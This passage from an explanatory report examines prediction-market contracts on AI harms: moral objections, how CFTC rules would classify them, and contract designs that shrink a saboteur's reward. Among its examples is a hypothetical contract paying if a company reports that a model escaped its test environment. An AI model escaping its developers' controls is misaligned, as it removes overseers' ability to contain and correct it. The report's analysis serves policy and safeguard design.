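Sandel reads the history differently. He says life insurance became respectable only after people had separated it from gambling, in Britain through the insurable-interest law of 1774 and in America by stressing the protection of families. A man who insures his own life makes a bet he hopes to lose. Sandel's reading is the better one, and it supports letting a hospital insure against its losses much more than it supports letting a stranger bet on them. Attitudes can also change from acceptance to repugnance. Roth's list of repugnant markets includes slavery, which Americans once practiced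 openly, so a change in attitude doesn't show which attitude was right.

### Other people who profit from danger

Insurers make money because the world is dangerous, and few people think worse of them for it. But life insurers do better when their customers live, and hurricane insurers do better when the weather is calm, so both resemble NO holders. Arms makers are closer to YES holders, since a war can bring them orders. They defend their trade by saying that their customers may need the weapons to protect themselves, but many people still condemn it.

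Annuities are a harder case for the objection. The seller of an annuity pays a customer a yearly income for life, so, as Roth notes, it profits if the customer dies early, yet hardly anyone objects to annuities. Standing to gain from a death therefore can't be enough to make a transaction wrong. Annuities seem acceptable because the customer also gets something worth having, an income that won't run out.

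Sandel uses a similar test. Investors who bought life insurance policies from people with AIDS gave them money when they needed it, and he thinks this benefit has to count in the market's favor. In an online death pool, players paid $15 to guess which celebrities would die that year, for a top prize of $3,000. Only the players got anything from it. Someone who holds YES on an AI accident likewise gives nothing to its victims, unless the market price helps to protect people.

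Banning event contracts would also leave larger profits from disaster untouched. Roth points out that someone who expected the Iran conflict to close the Strait of Hormuz could make far more by trading crude oil than on a prediction market. This doesn't justify the event contract, but people who object only to the smaller profit should explain the moral difference, which may be that the oil market also supplies people with oil.

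### If the forecast saves lives

Suppose a jump in the price of the accident contract leads regulators to take a fleet of self-driving buses off the road, saving ten passengers' lives. It would be hard to tell those passengers that the bets were too offensive to allow. Brennan and Jaworski think the benefit would be enough to justify allowing the bets. Sandel would weigh it against the damage to people's character. Roth, who doesn't judge morality by consequences alone, still wants people who support a ban to admit its downsides.

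So a large enough benefit would probably persuade most of them. But the benefit is uncertain, because officials have seldom acted on prediction market prices, and unpaid forecasters might have given the same warning. The market deserves credit only for lives that its prices would save and a survey of forecasters wouldn't. A contract on deaths that would save no additional lives is hard to distinguish from a death pool.

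### Four pairs of cases

Changing one feature of a bet at a time helps to show which complaint matters.

Two sites run markets on whether an AI system will kill 1,000 people, one in play money called mana and the other in dollars. Roth observes that people accept some acts as gifts but find them repugnant when money changes hands, and most people would probably object more to the dollar market. Its traders have more reason to want the deaths. But an epidemiologist who predicts an epidemic also has some reason to hope she was right, and few people would say she should have kept quiet. A small stake doesn't guarantee respect for the victims either, since a player who bets mana and jokes about the death toll treats them worse than a hospital that spends $150,000 on the dollar market to protect itself.

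**Giving away the winnings.** Ann paid $40 for 1,000 YES shares in the accident contract, which will pay $1,000 if a crash kills ten people. Suppose she promises the whole payout to the victims' families. She would then have no financial reason to want a crash, and Ben and the other NO holders would in effect be insuring the families, with Ann paying the premium. This arrangement seems unobjectionable. If she pledges only her $960 profit, she still gets her $40 back if people die and loses it if they don't, so the complaint would apply, but only to that $40.

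A speculator and a hospital group each own YES shares that will pay $5 million if attackers use an AI agent to shut the group's hospitals. The attack would also cost the group $5 million, so the group is hedging and would gain nothing overall. The hurricane experiment suggests that most people would excuse the group, as they excused the manager who was protecting his firm. The manager wasn't in physical danger himself, so a hedger doesn't have to be a potential victim to escape blame. But if the group's shares paid $8 million, it would profit by $3 million from the attack and deserve the same criticism as the speculator.

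A contract on AI harm can concern a named victim or a yearly total. One contract might pay if an AI-guided drone kills a particular general this year, and the general could check its price every day. Another might pay if a database records more than 500 AI incidents this year. Nobody can say in advance which people those incidents will involve, and many of them may not injure anyone.

In 2009, Wall Street banks planned to pool life insurance policies and sell bonds backed by the payouts. Sandel thinks this may be somewhat less troubling than waiting for one man to die, because the buyers would have had no reason to want any particular person dead. But they would still have lost money if people in general had lived longer, so they would have had a reason to want people to die sooner.

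A bet on the number of deaths can also be as cruel as a bet on one person's death. In 1765, Londoners bet on how many of a small group of destitute migrants nearby would die. The bettors didn't need to know any of the migrants' names, and they could have brought them food. A bet on a total is less offensive when the victims are unknown and the bettor can't reach them.

### Which AI contracts the objection applies to

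All three complaints are strongest against contracts on the death of a named person, or on how many people will die in a disaster that has already begun. They are also strong against a misuse contract that is still trading while an attack forces a hospital to turn ambulances away, because the patients are identifiable and a trader who knows how to stop the attack should tell the hospital.

The misuse and accident contracts are less objectionable before any attack or crash, because nobody knows who the victims will be. But people who hold YES still stand to gain from serious harm, and that needs a justification, such as hedging a risk or providing a warning that people will use.

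The catastrophe contract is the most awkward case. Its victims are unknown, so the bet is less of an insult to anyone in particular, but wanting 1,000 strangers to die is surely worse than wanting one to die. A reliable warning of such a disaster would justify a great deal of offense, but prices for rare catastrophes aren't reliable.

A trader with a contract on the yearly total of incidents has little reason to want any particular incident to happen, unless the count is close to the threshold near the end of the year. Even then, the moral objection is serious only if the incidents involve serious harm.

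The objection is weakest for near misses. Suppose a contract pays if an AI system orders a dangerous dose of a drug and a nurse stops the order before it reaches the patient, but not if the patient is hurt. Someone who bought the contract might want the AI to make the mistake, which isn't admirable. But once the AI has made it, the buyer wants the nurse to catch it.

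## Which event contracts US law forbids, and where AI incidents fall

No US law singles out bets on AI incidents. Congress gave the CFTC power to forbid event contracts on a short list of subjects that doesn't include AI. Whether the agency can forbid an AI contract therefore depends on what else the contract is about, and often on a few words in its terms. The list covers a contract that pays if hackers with a political motive black out New York, but probably not one that pays if a fault in a driverless bus kills ten people, even though somebody would profit from other people's misfortune in either case.

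### What Congress put on the list

Until 2000, a US exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new futures contract and had to show that the contract served an economic purpose, such as helping businesses hedge. Congress then let exchanges certify their own contracts. An exchange declares that a contract complies with the law, and can open trading on the next business day.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the overhaul of financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, gave the agency back some control in 2010. It added the Special Rule, under which the CFTC may forbid an event contract that is contrary to the public interest and involves an enumerated activity. As the CFTC sets them out, these are

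- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- similar activity that the agency adds by rule.

By June 2026 the agency had never added one.

Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the Special Rule, told the Senate that the rule should prevent markets that would "allow citizens to profit from devastating events". An AI disaster would fit that description, but the statute lists activities, not outcomes, and accidents are not on the list, however many people they kill. Congress could ban a subject outright, and in the same Act it banned futures on film box-office receipts, a month after the CFTC had approved the first ones. Onions and box-office receipts are the only things excluded from the law's definition of a commodity.

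### Two bans, both on elections

The CFTC put the Special Rule into practice in 2011 with Regulation 40.11, which bars exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. The regulation doesn't define any of these terms, and its ban doesn't mention the public-interest finding that the statute calls for.

The CFTC has used these powers to forbid contracts only twice, and both times the subject was an election. In 2012 it blocked contracts from the exchange Nadex on who would win the presidency and each house of Congress. In 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house. It argued that betting on an election is gambling and that gambling is gaming, and it worried that the bets could damage elections or people's trust in them. (A third case, over contracts on American football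 games, ended in 2021 when the exchange ErisX withdrew them a day before the deadline.)

Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favor. She held that gaming means playing games, and that the enumerated activity has to be part of the event being bet on, not part of the betting. If staking money on something uncertain were enough, every event contract would count as gaming. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025 and now says its reasoning in both bans was wrong. It has never ruled on a contract about violence, so the best guide to how it would treat one is the rule it wrote in 2026.

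### The new rule

Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) describes an earlier, stricter proposal from 2024, which would have treated every contract on an enumerated activity as contrary to the public interest without individual review. The agency withdrew it in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig. It asked for comments in March, received about 3,500, and published a different proposal in June. It approved the final rule on 4 December, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

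The final rule keeps the main parts of the June proposal. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) gives the same timetable and much the same definition of gaming, and Gayed reports the same test for when a contract involves an activity. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the 2011 regulation stays in force until February 2027 at the earliest.

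The examples below, from the June proposal, show how the agency interprets its test, though it could decide a real case differently.

### Three conditions for a ban

The CFTC can forbid a contract only if it finds that the contract is based on an event, involves an enumerated activity, and is contrary to the public interest.

Whether a contract is based on an event is usually obvious, but there are exceptions. Changes in share prices, interest rates and exchange rates don't count. The Special Rule therefore wouldn't reach a bet that an AI company's shares will lose half their value, even if a fatal accident is the likeliest cause. (Other financial laws might.)

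Most other events qualify under a definition that requires them to have a financial, commercial or economic consequence and to be "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". But an AI developer that buys YES in a contract on an accident involving its own product can cause that accident. Read literally, the definition might then take the contract out of the Special Rule, even though this is when there is most reason to forbid it. The agency could still act under a separate provision, which stops exchanges from listing contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation".

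The second condition determines how most contracts are classified. Under the new rule, a contract involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the settlement. The CFTC illustrates this with the Strait of Hormuz. A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict there involves war, but a contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait doesn't. Although a war would cut the flow of oil, the second contract settles on a measurement of commercial shipping.

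The agency treats crime the same way. A contract on whether somebody will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, would be convicted of fraud doesn't. The second contract depends on a court's judgment, which is a lawful act. The CFTC adds that such a contract could be useful to people whose money is tied up in the case.

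### Contracts that don't mention violence

An exchange can't avoid review just by leaving violence out of a contract's wording. The CFTC gives the example of a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date. Assassination could put him out of office, so the contract involves assassination unless its terms exclude that cause. It would no longer involve assassination if the exchange rewrote it to pay only on electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death.

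By this standard, the Pentagon's sample contract on the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy would need review today, because a war or an assassination could bring the monarchy down. PAM's indices of economic health should pass.

Other examples are harder to reconcile with the principle. A war could push oil above $120 a barrel, and a terrorist attack could lead airports to tighten their screening, yet the CFTC says contracts on these outcomes don't involve war or terrorism. The best explanation may be that something lawful, such as trading on an oil market or a decision by officials, comes between the violence and the payout, whereas an assassination would vacate the presidency directly.

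The difference matters for the hospital group's hedge, which pays if an AI company's service is down for 24 hours in a row. A cyberattack by a hostile state could cause such an outage. The exchange could compare the contract to the one on oil shipments, since uptime is also a commercial measurement. But the CFTC says that a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment plants are still working involves war, because an attack could stop them. An attack could also stop an AI company's data center.

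If the agency followed the second comparison, the exchange would have to exclude outages caused by attacks. The hospital group would then have no hedge in one of the cases where it most needs the money.

### Where six AI contracts fall

The table adds two contracts to the four sample ones. The first, on an attack on New York's power grid, is the CFTC's own example. The second is invented and pays if a named AI company publicly reports that one of its models escaped the company's test environment. Apart from the CFTC's classification of the grid attack as terrorism, the last two columns are this report's interpretation of the June text, not agency rulings.

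| Contract | Enumerated activity | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: a fault in a self-driving system kills ten people in one crash | Probably none | No review |
| Misuse: attackers use an AI agent to break into a hospital group, which turns patients away | Unlawful activity, and terrorism unless the terms exclude political attacks | Review, probably a ban |
| Catastrophe: an event with AI as a primary cause kills 1,000 people or does $100 billion of damage | Terrorism and war, unless the terms exclude them | Review, probably a ban |
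| Yearly total: a database counts more than 500 AI incidents | Unclear, since some of the incidents are crimes | Probably allowed |
| Grid attack: state-sponsored or politically motivated hackers stop electricity transmission in New York for over 24 hours | Terrorism | Almost certainly a ban |
| Disclosure: a company reports that a model escaped its tests | None | No review |

The CFTC counts a cyberattack, such as one on a power grid, as terrorism if it causes serious disruption, aims to coerce or intimidate, and has some connection to a political or social cause. In the CFTC's example, a federal cybersecurity agency has to attribute the attack to a group with such a cause. The definition applies whether an AI agent or a person carries out the attack.

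Elsewhere, however, the proposal limits terrorism to violent or destructive acts outside the United States, on the grounds that attacks at home are unlawful anyway. A contract on an attack comes under review whether the attack is classed as terrorism or as a crime, but the label could affect the outcome. EconoTimes reports that the agency expects to forbid contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war "in the overwhelming majority of cases", and mentions no such forecast for ordinary crimes.

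**The misuse contract** plainly involves unlawful activity, because breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime. It may also involve terrorism, because it would pay out regardless of the attackers' motive. A gang seeking a ransom would be merely criminal, but a political group might shut the hospitals to frighten people.

The Madoff example suggests a way around the rule. The exchange could pay if federal prosecutors charge somebody with using an AI agent to shut down a hospital, instead of paying on the attack itself. A criminal charge is a lawful act by officials, so on the CFTC's reasoning the contract might escape review. Yet somebody could still win the bet by attacking a hospital. The attacker would wait longer for his money and would lose the bet if prosecutors never charged anyone, but he could win without going to prison, since prosecutors can charge a person they can't arrest.

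Betting on Madoff's conviction was harmless because his crime was already over, so nobody could commit it to win the bet. The agency could close most of the gap by applying the Madoff reasoning only to crimes committed before the contract opened.

**The accident contract.** The list of enumerated activities doesn't include honest mistakes. A company might break a safety law in the lead-up to a fatal crash, and the CFTC says it would survey the relevant laws in doubtful cases. But the contract pays on a software fault whether or not anyone broke the law. The principle about neutral wording covers contracts that could pay out because of terrorism, war or assassination without naming them, but it doesn't mention ordinary crime.

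The exchange would still be wise to exclude deliberate interference, in case investigators describe something a terrorist planted as a "fault". The exclusion would also deny a payout to an outsider who sabotages the bus, so the rule encourages a safer contract in this case.

So an exchange could offer a bet on ten deaths without a public-interest review. It would have to certify that the contract isn't readily susceptible to manipulation, and the agency can suspend a listing while it investigates a false certification. But for now, Kalshi's policy against markets tied to deaths is a bigger obstacle than the Special Rule.

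The CFTC could add deadly accidents to the list as a similar activity. That would require a new rule, and the one it has just approved took almost nine months from the first request for comments. The CFTC would also have to explain which listed activity a deadly accident resembles, given that terrorism, assassination and war are deliberate violence and gaming is usually harmless.

**The catastrophe contract.** An event that kills 1,000 people with AI as a primary cause could be a software failure, a terrorist attack with an engineered disease, or a strike by autonomous weapons. Because the contract's terms allow all of these, it involves terrorism and war. An exchange could limit the contract to accidents, but the official inquiry would then have to establish that nobody intended the harm, which may be the hardest thing to find out after a disaster on that scale. The limit would also exclude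 some of the cases people most want a warning about.

An exchange could argue that a yearly count of AI incidents in a database is a measurement, like the flow of oil through the strait. A critic could reply that shipping oil is legal, while many of the incidents in the count are frauds and break-ins. The statute also covers contracts on the extent of an occurrence, which might include the amount of crime in a year. An even more literal objection is that the incident that takes the count past 500 could be a drone strike. The exchange can avoid most of these objections by counting only accidents, or by leaving out military and political attacks.

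**The disclosure contract** falls outside the Special Rule because publishing a report is lawful, whatever the escaped model did. It does little to encourage violence, but it could reward concealment, because the company decides whether and when to publish the report and how to word it. The company's staff also know about the report before anyone else. An employee who holds YES would profit if the company disclosed the escape, while one who holds NO would have a reason to delay the report or describe the escape as something milder.

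The CFTC has dealt with this kind of problem before. In 2010 it approved the box-office contracts under exchange rules that required film studios trading on their own films to keep their box-office data from their traders. Employees who compiled the figures couldn't trade. Anyone who held a large position and controlled a film's marketing budget or release date had to tell the exchange about those decisions. An exchange could ask the same of AI companies, though a developer whose model has escaped would have more to hide than any studio did.

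### Ninety days

The agency must begin any review within ten days of the contract's listing. The review period starts when the agency identifies in writing the contract, the enumerated activity and the reasons for concern.

| Day of the review | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 | The exchange must have the agency's written concerns by now |
| 30 | The exchange may respond, and may offer changes or safeguards |
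| 60 | The director of market oversight may recommend a decision, if the general counsel agrees |
| 70 | The exchange may reply to the recommendation |
| 90 | The commission may issue an order forbidding the contract |

If the commission issues no order, the contract may now stay on the market, according to EconoTimes. Under the 2011 regulation, the commission had to end a review by approving or disapproving the contract. A review can run longer only if the exchange asks for more time or agrees to it.

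Trading can continue during the review. The CFTC can ask an exchange to suspend a contract, but no statute requires the exchange to comply. The agency accepts that some contracts will therefore trade before it forbids them, and that it will then have to close out everyone's positions.

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on 1 March that pays if hackers shut down a hospital group by the end of April. If the commission starts its review on the last possible day, 11 March, it has until 9 June to decide. By then the contract will have paid out or expired, and a saboteur could have bought it, attacked the hospitals and collected the money. The proposal would allow one order to cover a group of similar contracts, which should discourage an exchange from relisting the same contract the next month.

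The ten-day limit for starting a review could also matter a great deal for AI. An exchange might list a neutrally worded contract on outages when nobody is worried about them. If a wave of political attacks begins two months later, the contract effectively becomes a bet on terrorism, but it is too late to start a review. The CFTC would have to rely on its general powers against manipulation. It also has to spot doubtful contracts among the filings it receives, which it says have risen markedly in number.

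### What counts as the public interest

When the agency reviews a contract, it weighs the contract's value for hedging and price discovery against its dangers, and no single factor is decisive. EconoTimes lists the dangers as threats to a fair settlement, market manipulation or disruption, misuse of confidential information, and strain on the exchange's ability to enforce its rules. The June proposal also mentions the potential to encourage illicit behavior.

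The misuse contract would do badly on nearly all of them. A hospital group has a real loss to hedge, but an insurer could usually cover it better. The contract's price would be a poor guide to a 1% risk. Someone abroad could cause the event, and a technician could trade on what he knows about the backups. The FBI would also have to work out what part the AI agent played.

If the agency reviewed the yearly total, the contract should fare much better. Few people could change the count enough to affect the payout unless it was already near the threshold, and insurers and regulators could use a forecast of the count.

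The CFTC may still overrate the information in some contracts. It cites the Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi's economic forecasts as evidence that prediction markets are informative. But economic statistics come out regularly and many experts forecast them. Traders have neither advantage with AI disasters, so the paper provides little support for a contract on one.

The June proposal says that a review should focus on specific potential harms and not on a broad inquiry into the public good, which leaves no obvious way to count a contract's offensiveness against it. A contract that rewards an attack on a hospital could still be forbidden because of the harm it might cause. If the only objection is that people are making a game of the patients, the contract would be harder to forbid, although Lincoln said in 2010 that she wanted to prevent something close to this.

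Lincoln, now a former senator, wrote to the CFTC in April 2026 that it should prohibit contracts that refer directly to specific acts of terrorism, the assassination of named people or military operations, but not contracts that help people manage real economic exposure. The hospital's outage contract should be legal by that test, whatever the agency decides about data centers and enrichment plants.

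### Who wanted a flat ban

Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley of Oregon, told the CFTC in April that it should prohibit all contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sport, and that it already had the power to do so. The Pechanga Band of Indians argued that the statute itself bars contracts on the activities it lists. According to the CFTC, the trading firm Susquehanna and an industry group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets, argued instead that the agency may forbid a contract only after finding that it is contrary to the public interest.

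The industry has the better legal argument. Under the statute, the agency "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest, which would be odd wording if Congress had meant to forbid all of them. But the senators have a good practical point about terrorism. If the agency expects to reject nearly every contract on an attack, reviewing them case by case mostly gives people up to 100 days to trade each one. Congress could fix that by banning such contracts outright. A ban on the senators' five subjects would still not cover the accident contract, because accidents aren't among them.

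Better Markets, an advocacy group that favors stricter financial regulation, was among those who wanted the CFTC to define gaming by the features of gambling. The CFTC objected that every event contract would then be gaming, as Judge Cobb had said. That definition would bring the accident and disclosure contracts under review, which might appeal to someone worried about AI contracts. It would also bring in contracts on elections and the Academy Awards, leaving reviewers even less time for the few contracts that might get somebody killed.

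Much of the interest in that definition comes from sports contracts, which according to Gayed reached about $6 billion in December 2025 alone, across 1.55 million customer accounts. States have tried to regulate these contracts as gambling, but the CFTC says federal law gives it sole authority over registered exchanges. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2026, though other lawsuits continue. If the CFTC's view prevails, a state couldn't use its gambling laws to stop a registered exchange from offering bets on AI deaths.

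### Trading that moves abroad

The Special Rule applies only to exchanges and clearinghouses registered with the CFTC. If they can't list a contract, people may trade it somewhere with fewer safeguards. The soldier accused of betting on the Venezuelan raid turned to Polymarket after he failed to open an account at a regulated US exchange.

Losing that trade may make saboteurs harder to identify. From 29 January 2027, exchanges supervised by the CFTC will have to collect data on who their traders are, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). A saboteur who buys his shares abroad may leave no such record for American investigators.

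Other countries offer ordinary traders no obvious alternative to US markets. Binary options, like event contracts, pay a fixed sum or nothing. The European Union's securities regulator banned their sale to retail investors in 2018, and Britain followed with a permanent ban in 2019. British betting exchanges do take bets on elections and other events, but they are licensed as gambling businesses. Traders are more likely to turn to a cryptocurrency exchange that accepts customers from almost anywhere.

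A ban may drive trade abroad. That risk is a good reason to allow contracts that businesses would use to hedge, because without them those businesses would lose their protection or have to buy it from an exchange abroad that might not pay. It is a poor reason to allow a contract on a terrorist attack, because although some people would bet on the attack anyway, a ban that keeps most American money out will make the foreign market shallower and leave a saboteur less to win.

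## Contract designs that reduce the reward for causing harm

A regulator can ban a dangerous contract, but an exchange can also redesign it so that a saboteur has less to gain. The exchange can cap winnings, tie the payout to a different event, check who is trading, or withhold payment until investigators have finished. A government or company can also collect forecasts without offering the public any payout. Most of these changes also discourage honest traders, so the forecasts draw on less information.

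The misuse contract is the hardest to make safe. In the shallow market of the earlier examples, where *b* is $10,000 and YES costs 1 cent, an attacker who is certain to shut down a hospital group could win up to $46,000. A researcher who correctly puts the risk at 5% can expect to make $413. A good design cuts the attacker's maximum profit by much more than the researcher's expected profit.

### Paying a bonus when nothing goes wrong

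Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, identified the payment rules that give forecasters no reason to do harm. The "principal" is whoever pays for the forecasts and cares about the outcome. A rule is principal-aligned if no forecaster can raise his expected payment by doing something that leaves the principal worse off. For a yes-or-no question about a disaster, this means a forecaster must never receive more if the disaster happens than if it doesn't, whatever he has forecast.

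A YES share on a harmful event rewards its holder for causing it, and so does an ordinary payment for accuracy. Suppose a hospital group pays a forecaster $100, minus $100 times her Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome). If the risk of an attack is 10% and she reports it honestly, she makes $91 on average. If she arranges the attack and forecasts 100%, she makes $100. The group can fix this by adding a $100 bonus for a year without an attack.

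| What the forecaster does | Average payment | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the risk at 10% and reports it honestly | $91 | $181 |
| Causes the attack and forecasts 100% | $100 | $100 |
| Prevents the attack and forecasts 0% | $100 | $200 |

The bonus doesn't depend on what she forecasts, so honesty still pays best. It also gives her a reason to help the hospital.

However, Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned rule costs more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. In the hospital market, the automated market maker can lose at most about $46,000 if an attack happens, however many people trade. But if 1,000 people trade, any of them might be the attacker, so each needs a bonus of more than $46,000. The exchange would have to promise them more than $46 million in total, and in most years it would have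 to pay. A hospital group could afford bonuses for a panel of ten forecasters, but an open market would be too expensive for anyone to fund this way.

### Why NO holders don't cancel out the danger

People who hold NO shares have a reason to prevent the event, but that may not make special contract designs unnecessary. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also put effort into helping or obstructing it. Those who bet on success help the project, and those who bet on failure obstruct it. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted, but the rest changes the outcome.

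In the version with two equally cautious traders, each trader's incentive to interfere is proportional to the gap between their estimate and the market price. Suppose YES costs 4 cents because one trader puts the chance at 14% and the other at 1%. The gaps are about 10 points and 3 points, so the YES holder's incentive to cause the event is over three times the NO holder's incentive to prevent it. In this model, the combined effort makes the event more likely whenever the price is below 50 cents, as it would be for nearly every disaster contract.

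The model assumes that causing the event costs as much as preventing it, which is rarely true of an attack on a hospital. Even so, the model gives reason to doubt that traders trying to cause the event and traders trying to prevent it will offset each other. Ottaviani and Sørensen left solutions to later work.

### Limits on winnings

The simplest practical safeguard is a limit on each trader's position, which exchanges should set in shares rather than dollars. PAM, the Pentagon's planned market, would have limited bets to $100. In the hospital market, $100 buys 6,957 YES shares, so an attacker would still make about $6,900 under that limit. A trader limited to 1,000 YES shares would pay about $10 for them and make about $990 from an attack.

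A per-trader limit works if it keeps the largest possible gain below the cost of an attack. If an attack costs at least $2,000, counting time, equipment and moral reluctance, a $990 gain won't cover it, even if the attacker is sure he won't get caught. But nobody knows the true minimum cost, and AI agents may be lowering it. An attacker could also get around the limit by using several accounts. With three, he could make nearly $3,000, which is more than the $2,000 minimum in this example.

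Limits also reduce the reward for research. The researcher who puts the risk at 5% could expect to make only $39 with 1,000 shares, and her purchase would raise the price from 1 cent to 1.1 cents. Seventeen people who agreed with her would each have to buy the maximum to bring the price to 5 cents. Hahn and Tetlock (2006) note in their introduction to *Information Markets* that some markets, such as the Iowa Electronic Markets, seem to predict well with small stakes. But those markets are best known for elections, where traders can read the polls for free.

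In a chapter of the same book, Hanson proposes setting each trader's limit according to what that trader already stands to lose. Suppose an employee would gain at least $200 in professional reputation if a project finishes on time, and the company thinks a $100 stake in success is enough to keep him honest. The company can then let him pay $50 for a contract that returns $100 if the project is late, because he would still be at least $100 better off if it finished on time.

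This could safely bring some insiders' knowledge into an AI market. An engineer who would lose $50,000 on her company's shares after a fatal accident could hold 25,000 YES shares and still be worse off if the accident happened. But she would need her employer's permission to trade, the exchange would have to know her finances, and she could sell her company's shares the next day. Someone who would lose nothing from an accident shouldn't hold any YES shares. Hanson proposes first giving such people a bonus for the good outcome, then letting them trade away some or all of it, but no more. That is affordable within one company, but a market open to anyone would run into the cost that Shi and colleagues identified.

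### Yearly totals in place of single events

Hanson also suggests estimating only large aggregates, which one person can't easily change. A yearly total of AI incidents is one such aggregate, but a contract that pays $1 if the total passes 500 can still be manipulated, because a few extra incidents can trigger the payment when the total is just below the threshold.

An exchange can remove the threshold by paying in proportion to the count, for example a tenth of a cent per share for each incident in the database, up to $1 per share. A trader with 46,000 shares would then make $46 from one more attack. If the market expects 400 incidents, those shares would cost him about $18,400.

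Someone could still manufacture incidents in bulk. If an AI agent could produce 100 trivial ones, the same trader would make $4,600. To prevent this, the database would have to count only incidents above some level of harm and check reports before adding them. Weighting the count by deaths or damage would make it more useful, but if one disaster could then double the total, traders could again profit from causing one.

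Contracts on total incident counts are worst at warning a particular organization that it is at risk, which is what its security chief most wants from them. If the expected count rises from 400 to 450, insurers and regulators learn that AI failures are becoming more common, but a hospital doesn't learn that its own backups are a target. A researcher who knows that one hospital group has weak security can make almost nothing by trading on a national total, so she has little reason to trade.

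### Barring people who can decide the outcome

An exchange could bar the people best placed to cause the event from trading. For the accident contract, these could include the company's engineers, its suppliers and the crash investigators. Hanson calls limits on participation a crude strategy, and they work only if the exchange can identify dangerous people in advance. It can't do that for the misuse contract, because the attacker might be anyone with a laptop.

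Barring only some of the people who decide an outcome from betting on it may still help. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people who can trade in turn and then vote on the outcome they have bet on. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a later version by Chakraborty and Das, finds two kinds of equilibrium. If some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade, prices reflect the traders' true expectations. If all of them are likely to trade, they coordinate on an outcome that pays them, and outsiders learn nothing from the price. The exchange should therefore worry most about contracts whose outcome a small group controls completely, such as one on the wording of a company's own safety report.

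The ban costs the market whatever those people know. For an unreleased AI model, that is nearly everything worth knowing.

### Knowing who the traders are

In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, Hanson says that the first precaution against sabotage is to make sure investigators can subpoena trading records. A CFTC rule approved on 23 November 2026 goes much further. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, describes daily files, due by 9 a.m., with each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. The files must also name anyone who guarantees the account or has a financial interest of at least 10% in it. When the agency first proposed the rule, DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* pointed out that traders are used to giving less information when they open an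 account.

The new reporting regime begins in stages, although Tupikova gives its start as 29 January 2027. Exchanges have 12 months from publication to produce the identity files, so the files may not exist until late 2027.

Identity checks raise an attacker's chance of getting caught, though they don't shrink the prize. An attacker who can win $46,000, spends $2,000 on the attack and would pay $1 million to stay out of prison will go ahead only if he thinks that chance is below 4.4%. It could easily be higher if there is a list of the people who bought YES that week. The checks also make limits on shares harder to evade, since one person can't open three accounts.

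He could still ask a friend to trade for him. The 10% rule targets such arrangements, but it relies on somebody telling the exchange about them. The files also arrive the next morning, so they would help detectives after an attack more often than they would prevent one. They do little against an attacker in a country that won't arrest him.

An exchange that knows where its traders work could flag AI company employees who trade contracts on their own company, which would help catch insiders. But an engineer who wants to warn the public by trading might fear that her employer will find out, and Hanson's chapter recommends anonymous trading for this reason. The best compromise is probably to let the exchange and the regulator see her name while hiding it from other traders and her employer.

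### Holding back the winnings

An exchange could also delay paying YES holders until investigators have had time to find out who caused the event, and cancel the winnings of anyone involved. Suppose it holds the money for two years, and investigators have a 60% chance of identifying the attacker by then. Forfeiture has the same effect on him as a failed attack, so his chance of being paid falls from 100% to 40%. The most he can expect to make falls from $46,000 to about $11,800.

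Police can often identify a hacker but not arrest him. This penalty still works in those cases, because the exchange can keep his money without his cooperation.

Honest traders lose little from a delayed payout. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, a two-year delay makes a YES share worth about 7.5% less. A YES share on a 1% risk would then trade near 0.92 cents instead of 1 cent, a small error compared with others that affect such prices. If the exchange pays 4% interest on the winnings it holds, the discount disappears.

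The delay has to apply to early sales as well. Otherwise the attacker could shut down the hospitals at noon, sell his shares for 90 cents when the news breaks at one, and leave the buyer waiting for the investigation to finish. The exchange would have to hold back the profits of everyone who sold YES after the attack began. That would annoy many innocent traders, and some would avoid the market.

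### Hiding the price

Hanson's safeguards for markets on terrorist attacks, which Peter summarizes, include reducing traders' anonymity and keeping some prices secret. Secrecy protects sensitive information rather than deterring sabotage. Terrorists could learn from a public price which targets the authorities are worried about and which they have overlooked. A public price can also reveal a secret such as the weakness in internet encryption. If only officials see the price, they can use it as a warning without informing terrorists.

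Peter thinks hiding prices is harder than it sounds. A trader can often work out the hidden price from his own account, so the exchange would also have to delay telling him whether his order went through and how much money he has left to trade with. Many people won't trade on those terms. Hanson's plan would hide prices only for attacks expected soon, such as within the next week. Many contracts would cover a much longer period, and it isn't clear how the rule would apply to them.

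Keeping the price secret doesn't reduce an attacker's winnings, and it removes the main argument for a public market, which is that the public can see the price.

### The hospital contract after each change

The table gives the largest average gain, before subtracting the cost of the attack, for an attacker who is certain he can shut down the hospitals. It also gives the average profit of the honest researcher who puts the risk at 5%. The forfeiture rows assume that the exchange pays interest on the money it holds.

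| Version of the contract | Attacker | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $46,000 | $413 |
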